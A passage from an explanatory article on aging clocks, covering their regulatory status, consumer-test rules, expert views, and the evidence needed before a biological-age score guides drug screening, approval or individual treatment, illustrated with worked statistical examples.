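The useless drug appears to help an extra 8% of patients, although the model is right about 88% of all patients. Checking the model's accuracy across the whole trial could easily miss this problem, so researchers would have to check it separately in treated and untreated patients.

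The AIM-NASH study partly tested whether the tool stays accurate in treated patients. In the two trials with the necessary data, the tool kept its advantage in grading inflammation and ballooning both before and after treatment. But the later biopsies in both trials included patients on placebo, so a drug-specific error could have gone unnoticed. Pathologists can check for such an error by grading the slides from each group. The equivalent check for an aging clock would require data on illness and death in both groups.

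### The regulatory status of aging clocks

Regulators do not appear to have qualified any aging clock as a surrogate endpoint. AIM-NASH, in 2025, was the first AI tool that either FDA or EMA qualified for drug trials, so it is very unlikely that either agency had qualified a machine-learned clock earlier. A qualification during 2026 would also be surprising, because Sehgal and colleagues still had doubts in August of that year. By FDA's grades, a clock is at most a candidate surrogate for slower aging.

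Companies can still include clocks in trials as exploratory measurements, as Insilico did with rentosertib, because approval doesn't depend on them. FDA could also qualify a clock for the more modest use of selecting trial participants who are likely to fall ill. That use requires only prognostic value, which the later clocks have. FDA took this path with kidney size in polycystic kidney disease, first qualifying it for choosing patients whose disease was likely to progress and later accepting it as a reasonably likely surrogate. But enlarged kidneys are part of the disease itself, so kidney size is more directly connected to the outcome than most methylation sites are.

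A drug that slows aging would also need an indication, the condition it is approved to treat. FDA has not recognized aging as one. The World Health Organization considered adding "old age" to its international list of diseases, but dropped the term before the list took effect in 2022, after critics warned that it would encourage discrimination. Accelerated approval has the further obstacle that it is only for serious conditions.

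The planned TAME trial would avoid these problems by counting diseases instead of measuring aging. Its designers want to give metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and see whether the drug delays a group of outcomes that includes heart attacks, strokes, cancer, dementia and death. FDA officials were receptive when the researchers presented the idea in 2015, but the researchers struggled for years to find funding. A successful result wouldn't depend on an aging clock, though blood samples from the trial could help test one.

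FDA has been more flexible about dogs, and is willing to consider a longer life as an animal drug's purpose. In February 2025 the company Loyal announced that FDA's veterinary center had accepted that its drug LOY-002 has a reasonable expectation of extending older dogs' lives. This is one requirement for conditional approval, which lets a company sell an animal drug while it collects the full evidence. Because dogs have short lives, it is practical to measure lifespan directly, and Loyal is doing so in a trial with about 1,300 dogs.

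### Biological-age tests for consumers

Rules for selling a biological-age test are much looser than those for using one to approve a drug. American laboratories that return health results to individuals need certification under a federal law, CLIA. The law covers the quality of the laboratory's work, such as whether its measurements are accurate and its staff are qualified, but doesn't require evidence that the result is useful for anyone's health.

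FDA could demand such evidence by treating the tests as medical devices, but for decades it has mostly chosen not to when a laboratory designs and runs its own test. It issued a rule in 2024 to end this policy. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and FDA formally withdrew it that September. FDA also generally doesn't review consumer tests sold only for general wellness.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still requires companies to have reliable scientific evidence for the health claims they advertise, and it has applied this standard to claims about telomere length, an earlier aging marker. In 2018 it settled with Telomerase Activation Sciences, which had advertised that its pills for lengthening telomeres reversed aging. The same standard applies to claims that a supplement makes people biologically younger, but the FTC usually acts after the product is on the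 market.

European law requires more evidence in advance. Under the EU's regulation on diagnostic tests, a test that provides information about a person's bodily state or risk of disease needs evidence that the marker is related to that state or risk, that the test measures the marker accurately, and that the results are valid in the people who will use it. What the regulation covers depends on the purpose the manufacturer declares, so a company has a reason to describe its clock as a lifestyle product. The existing cohort studies could support a claim about risk, but not a claim that a clock shows whether a treatment is working.

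## What should be shown before a score guides treatment

The evidence a clock needs depends on how people will use it, because a misleading clock may lead a laboratory to waste a few months on a useless compound, but it may lead a patient to take a harmful drug for years. Most published criteria for judging clocks describe a good measure of aging, which is not necessarily a good guide to treatment.

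### The consortium's criteria

The Biomarkers of Aging Consortium includes the designers of several clocks. In their 2023 paper for the consortium, Moqri and colleagues propose six kinds of criteria:

- *Feasibility.* The measurement is repeatable, takes little time compared with a lifespan, and doesn't kill the animal or harm the person.
- *Sensitivity to age.* Among people of the same age, the marker predicts death and tracks other signs of aging.
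- *Mechanism.* It reflects the processes in cells that underlie aging.
- *Generalizability.* It works in different populations and, ideally, in different tissues and species.
- *Response.* It rises with things that speed up aging and falls with things that slow it.
- *Cost.* It is cheap enough for large studies.

They describe these criteria as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for validating a marker. Some flexibility is sensible, because a rule that every marker must work in both humans and mice could exclude useful human markers. Telomeres, for example, shorten with age in human tissues but not in most strains of laboratory mice.

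However, none of the six criteria requires a treatment's effect on the score to indicate its effect on health. HbA1c would meet most of them, since it is cheap and repeatable to measure, tends to rise with age, predicts death, and falls with diet and exercise. Yet treatment in the ACCORD trial lowered it without lengthening lives. Moqri and colleagues address this separately, under clinical validation, where they write that a lower epigenetic age matters only if it comes with a real improvement, such as less disease or frailty.

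The response criterion can also become circular. Researchers sometimes count a drug as slowing aging partly because it lowers a clock, and then count the clock as valid because the drug lowers it. Moqri and colleagues propose avoiding this by starting with treatments that have independent evidence. This works in mice, where many treatments have lengthened life. For people, they name calorie restriction, exercise and a few other treatments with enough evidence to justify human trials, but much stronger evidence would be needed to show that these treatments slow human aging.

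### What a panel of experts can settle

*Challenges and recommendations for the translation of biomarkers of aging* (2024) surveyed experts about what keeps these markers out of the clinic. Kritchevsky, Zamora and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials*, list the six barriers it identified:

- too little data sharing
- no agreement on how to evaluate markers
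- uncertainty about when in life to treat aging
- inadequate criteria for clinical use
- health systems designed to treat diseases one by one
- results that don't point doctors to a clear action

The survey recommends developing markers that are reliable and responsive in individuals. This is demanding because most trials of clocks have reported only group averages.

Kritchevsky and colleagues studied what trials of aging treatments should measure. They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts discuss a subject and then vote on statements drawn from the discussion. They invited 31 people, chosen for their experience with clinical trials, age-related disease or drug regulation. Twenty-eight joined the discussions, and all 31 answered the survey. A statement reached consensus if at least 66% agreed with it or at least 66% disagreed.

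| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single blood or other fluid marker is a suitable main outcome | 0% | 6% | 94% |
| A panel of biomarkers is a suitable main outcome | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| An index or panel of health measurements is a suitable main outcome | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| The main outcome should cover several dimensions of health | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| We know how to tell fast agers from slow agers | 35% | 48% | 16% |

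The 94% vote is weaker evidence against clocks than it seems, because a clock combines many measurements. That makes it closer to a panel, and the experts were evenly split on panels. However, the paper reports elsewhere that 94% also rejected panels of blood markers as main outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the even split. About 60% would accept blood markers as secondary outcomes.

Twenty of the 31 voters agreed that "There is general agreement on what aging is," one short of the 21 needed for a consensus.

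The choice of experts also affects the answer. Kritchevsky and colleagues note that leaders in clinical aging research tend to be geriatricians, who emphasize physical and mental function, and that only four panelists had strong commercial or pharmaceutical experience. Kritchevsky also leads TAME, the planned trial that would count diseases. Horvath and Belsky helped write the consortium's paper, which is more hopeful about molecular markers.

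Experts can usefully agree on which diseases trials should count and how to measure walking speed, so that researchers can pool the results. But their agreement can't establish that lowering an aging-clock score prevents illness. As Kriukov and colleagues point out in *Do we actually need aging clocks?*, a Delphi panel can agree on a measure that turns out to predict poorly. Doctors widely accepted suppressing extra heartbeats as a treatment goal before the CAST trial showed that the drugs used to do it were killing patients.

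### The case for using clocks now

The planned TAME trial (Targeting Aging with Metformin) shows how long it can take to test a treatment by its effect on disease and death instead of on a score. Kritchevsky and colleagues report that detecting a 20% reduction in the trial's combined count of diseases and deaths would require treating and following 3,000 people for five years. The American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), which organizes the trial, describes it as a six-year project at 14 medical centers. AFAR's *The TAME Trial* still lists donors and participants among the trial's needs.

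Combining diseases already makes the trial much smaller. With two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction requires about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 630 events

In a trial of 3,000 people, about one in five would need to have an event within five years. If the trial counted only deaths, and 2% of participants died each year, it would need about 6,600 people.

A trial scored by a clock could be far smaller. Suppose a drug lowers a clock by 0.25 standard deviations, as calorie restriction lowered DunedinPACE after two years, and each person's readings a year apart have a correlation of 0.8. After adjusting for the first reading, a trial would need about

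4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.25² × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 180 people

A clock trial that follows 180 people for a year uses 180 person-years of follow-up, compared with 15,000 for TAME, so the follow-up for TAME could cover about 80 such trials. *Biomarkers of Aging–NIA Joint Symposium 2024*, a report on a meeting of the consortium and the US National Institute on Aging, similarly cites earlier signs that a treatment works and smaller trials as reasons for wanting clocks.

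The best argument for using clocks now is that they could help researchers choose which drugs get a trial like TAME. Without a clock, researchers rely on animal results, biological theory and the interests of funders, none of which is very reliable. A clock that improved these choices even slightly would be worth having, and it wouldn't need to be a valid surrogate. Moqri and colleagues list choosing candidates for longer tests as a separate use from replacing clinical outcomes. The argument is convincing, but it justifies using a clock only to choose the next experiment, and only if there is evidence that the clock improves the choice.

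Metformin itself shows why an early result can't replace the long trial. The Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial that began in the 1990s, tested metformin and a program of diet and exercise in people at high risk of diabetes. Within about three years, metformin had cut new cases of diabetes by 31% and the lifestyle program by 58%. Live Well News' *Lifestyle cut chronic disease. Metformin did not* (2026) reports on 1,173 participants who were checked two decades later. The lifestyle group had accumulated less chronic illness than the placebo group, but the metformin group had not.

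The early result ranked the two treatments correctly but made metformin look more useful for general health than it seems to have been. The later check covered only about a third of the original participants, so who was included may have affected the result. The later result makes success in TAME look less likely, though TAME would enroll older people and was not designed to select only people at risk of diabetes.

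### Measuring function instead

Walking speed and grip strength are also quick to measure, and people care about them directly. *Biomarkers of aging* (2025), a paper subtitled "functional aspects still trump molecular parameters", argues that researchers should use such measures as the benchmark for new molecular ones. It notes that regulators already accept some functional measures in trials for frailty and muscle loss. Of Kritchevsky and colleagues' experts, 65% thought a mobility test could be part of a main outcome.

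*Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* (Cummings and Kritchevsky, 2022) describes MK-0773, a treatment for muscle loss that substantially increased lean body mass but didn't improve leg strength or walking speed. If a trial had measured only lean mass, the drug would have looked successful.

Functional tests are least useful in middle age. Most healthy 45-year-olds walk well, so a drug that will keep them mobile at 80 may not improve their walking yet. A clock could add the most at this age, but researchers would also wait longest to find out whether it was right. In older people, a trial can measure function and clock scores together at little extra cost.

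### Building clocks from causes and treatments

Some researchers would rather improve clocks than abandon them. DamAge uses genetic evidence, and the mortality clocks of Tyshkovskiy and colleagues use data from treated animals. Huai and colleagues' success in worms supports the second approach.

The main obstacle in people is the lack of treatments with known effects on aging. Cummings and Kritchevsky recommend that trials store blood, tissue and images, so that researchers can later compare changes in a marker with changes in health. They also want standard outcomes, a central resource for marker measurements, and every trial to make its data available for pooled analysis. Kritchevsky and colleagues suggest adding measures of aging to trials that companies are running anyway, such as those of GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity.

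Trials in which the treatment failed would be as useful for testing clocks as trials in which it succeeded. If usable samples survive from the torcetrapib trial or ACCORD, researchers could measure protein clocks in them and see whether the readings gave any warning of the extra deaths. A clock that made torcetrapib look good would fail the test. Because the patients' outcomes are already known, researchers would not have to wait ten years for the answer.

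Such a test is fair only if the clock was not trained on data from the treatment. Even then, a model trained on three statins may do well on a fourth because it has learned what statins do to the blood. To find out how well the model would work on a new kind of drug, researchers should train it only on other kinds of treatment and then test it on statins.

### Predicting disease without an age

Kriukov and colleagues propose predicting illness directly, without estimating a biological age first. One advantage is that a predicted heart attack, unlike a biological age, can be checked against what happens.

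They are most hopeful about large health models such as Delphi-2M, which learn from long sequences of diagnoses and other health events much as language models learn from text. Separate forecasts for each disease also make it easier to judge treatments. If a drug lowers the predicted risk of cancer but raises that of stroke, a doctor can see both changes, while a single biological age might show only a small improvement.

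Kriukov and colleagues acknowledge that direct models also learn correlations. Even a perfect forecast can mislead badly. In an invented example, a drug reduces everyone's risk of a heart attack by a fifth. Doctors can tell from details that never enter the records which patients are at high risk, and they give the drug mostly to those patients.

| | Patients on the drug | Their heart attacks | Patients not on the drug | Their heart attacks |
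|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 800 | 128 (16%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Low risk | 100 | 4 (4%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| All | 900 | 132 (14.7%) | 1,100 | 85 (7.7%) |

A model trained on these records correctly predicts a risk of 14.7% for people on the drug and 7.7% for people not on it. A doctor who used the model to choose treatments would favor stopping the drug, which would raise every patient's risk by a quarter. Adding millions more records of the same kind would only make the two percentages more precise. Estimating the drug's effect would require either the missing details or a randomized trial of the drug.

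Kriukov and colleagues think clocks could probably serve as surrogate endpoints if they were accurate, consistent and generalizable, reported the uncertainty of every prediction, and passed extensive validation. They prefer clocks that first predict the risks of many diseases and then combine those risks into an age. The resulting age would have a clearer meaning, but it would still need evidence from treated people.

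### A standard for each use

No official standard covers every use of aging clocks. *Bridging expectations and science* (2025) points to a three-stage model from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The stages roughly cover whether a test measures reliably (analytical validity), whether the result relates to health (clinical relevance), and whether using the test helps anyone (utility).

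The table below lists similar requirements for four uses. Requirements in regular type come from the published proposals discussed in this section. Those in italics are inferences from the theory, trials and experiments described earlier, and no organization has adopted them as a standard.

| Evidence | Exploratory measurement | Screening candidates | Replacing outcomes in drug approval | Adjusting one person's treatment |
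|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Known measurement error | *Error small compared with the differences between candidates* | Similar results in different laboratories | Reliable in individuals, *with samples from several days* |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Same tissue and kind of people as in training | Uncertainty for each sample, *and separate tests for unusual candidates* | *Equal accuracy in treated and untreated people* | Uncertainty for each reading, *and data on people with similar illnesses and medicines* |
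| Randomized effects | *A control group, before crediting the treatment* | Response to treatments that work, *and none to treatments that don't* | Trials in which effects on the score predict effects on health | *A trial of clock-guided care that counts illness* |
| Agreement across treatment types | *Not needed* | *Correct results for types left out of training* | More than one treatment, *including different types* | *Every type the doctor might choose* |
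| Safety outcomes | *Ordinary trial monitoring* | *Toxicity tests before use in people* | *Long follow-up for harms the score misses* | *Known long-term safety, and separate checks for harm* |
| Evaluator not used in the search | *Clocks named in advance, with all results reported* | Functional tests, *or survival* | *Outcome trials not used to build the score* | *Health outcomes that the doctor wasn't using to adjust treatment* |

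For exploratory use, a clock needs little more than a reliable test and honest reporting. Kriukov and colleagues' rule is to "stay within the domain", which means that a clock trained on adult blood should be applied only to adult blood. A researcher who breaks the rule can still learn something about the clock, but shouldn't report the result as a change in someone's age.

Before using a clock to screen treatments, researchers need to know how often it passes treatments that don't work and how often it misses ones that do. They need to test it on both kinds, assigning animals or people to treatments at random and not telling the analysts which treatment each received. The next test should measure health directly instead of using another clock.

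For drug approval, Cummings and Kritchevsky require evidence that the change caused by treatment predicts the size of the health benefit, and that this holds for more than one treatment. Establishing this trial-level association takes many trials. Under the German cut-off described earlier, the lower confidence limit of the correlation must be at least 0.85. If trials measured every effect without error, about 15 would usually be enough with a true correlation of 0.95, and about 85 with 0.90. Real trials measure effects with some error, so more would be needed. *Advances in anti-aging Drug research leveraging multi-omics and artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that few aging markers have been validated as surrogates in large randomized trials.

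Cummings and Kritchevsky also think that the treatment, the clock and the health outcome must belong to the same causal pathway, and that a clock whose workings nobody understands is unlikely to qualify. Strong agreement between the clock and the health outcome across many kinds of treatment could partly make up for not understanding the mechanism, but understanding it helps researchers recognize when a new drug is an exception, as it did with CETP blockers and LDL cholesterol.

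Using a clock to adjust one person's treatment requires all the evidence that approval does, and more. The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to ordinary care or to care in which doctors adjust treatment until the clock's score falls, and then count illness and deaths in both groups. ACCORD was a trial of this kind for HbA1c. Less evidence is needed if a doctor uses the clock only to choose between treatments already shown to improve health, because a wrong choice would then usually do less harm.

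### One clock, two decisions

An example with invented numbers shows why a clock can be good enough for a laboratory but not for a clinic. A company has 100 candidate drugs, of which 10 lengthen life, 70 do nothing and 20 shorten it. The clock flags 80% of the drugs that lengthen life (its sensitivity) and 20% of the others (its false-positive rate).

| True effect | Candidates | Flagged by the clock |
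|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 10 | 8 |
| None | 70 | 14 |
| Harmful | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 26 |

The share of flagged drugs that are beneficial is

8 / (8 + 18) ≈ 31%

This is very good for choosing what to test next. If the company runs outcome trials on the 26 flagged drugs, and the trials give correct answers, it will find eight that work. A random 26 would contain two or three. The company misses two drugs that work, but it avoids 74 trials.

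Now suppose a clinic skips the outcome trials and prescribes the flagged drugs. Each beneficial drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 people treated, and each harmful one causes 20. If patients are spread evenly across the 26 drugs, the average number of deaths prevented per 1,000 people is

(8 × 10 − 4 × 20) / 26 = 0

Selecting drugs by the clock tripled the share that are beneficial, but prescribing them saves no lives on average. Each patient has a 31% chance of getting a drug that helps and a 15% chance of getting one that harms. Choosing at random from all 100 candidates would be worse, causing 3 deaths per 1,000, so the clock does provide information, but not enough to act on without an outcome trial.

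The sensitivity and false-positive rate also don't show whether the wrongly flagged drugs are harmful or just useless. If the clock flagged seven harmful drugs and 11 useless ones, both rates would stay the same, but prescribing the flagged drugs would cause about 2 extra deaths per 1,000 people. This could happen if some harmful drugs lower the clock's score by suppressing protective responses.

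A second clock helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first but its errors were independent, both clocks would flag about 6.4 beneficial drugs and 3.6 others, so 64% of the drugs flagged by both would work. If it repeated the first clock's results exactly, the figure would stay at 31%, but people would be more confident because the clocks agreed.

For nine out of ten flagged drugs to be beneficial, the clock's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1%. To show that it had, researchers would need to test the clock on about 300 treatments known not to work, and it would have to flag none of them. This is because when a test makes no errors in *n* trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*.

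Screening drugs takes far less evidence. If a clock wrongly flagged 10 of 50 treatments known not to work, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. Even at 33%, about a fifth of the drugs it flagged would be beneficial, twice the share in the original list.

A company that screens this way should also run outcome tests on some of the drugs the clock rejected. Otherwise it will never learn which useful drugs the clock misses, and it could lose a whole class of them from its research, as would have happened to acarbose with the mouse liver clock. In the example, testing ten of the 74 rejected drugs would find at least one of the two missed drugs only about a quarter of the time, so companies would have to pool their results to measure the clock's sensitivity well.
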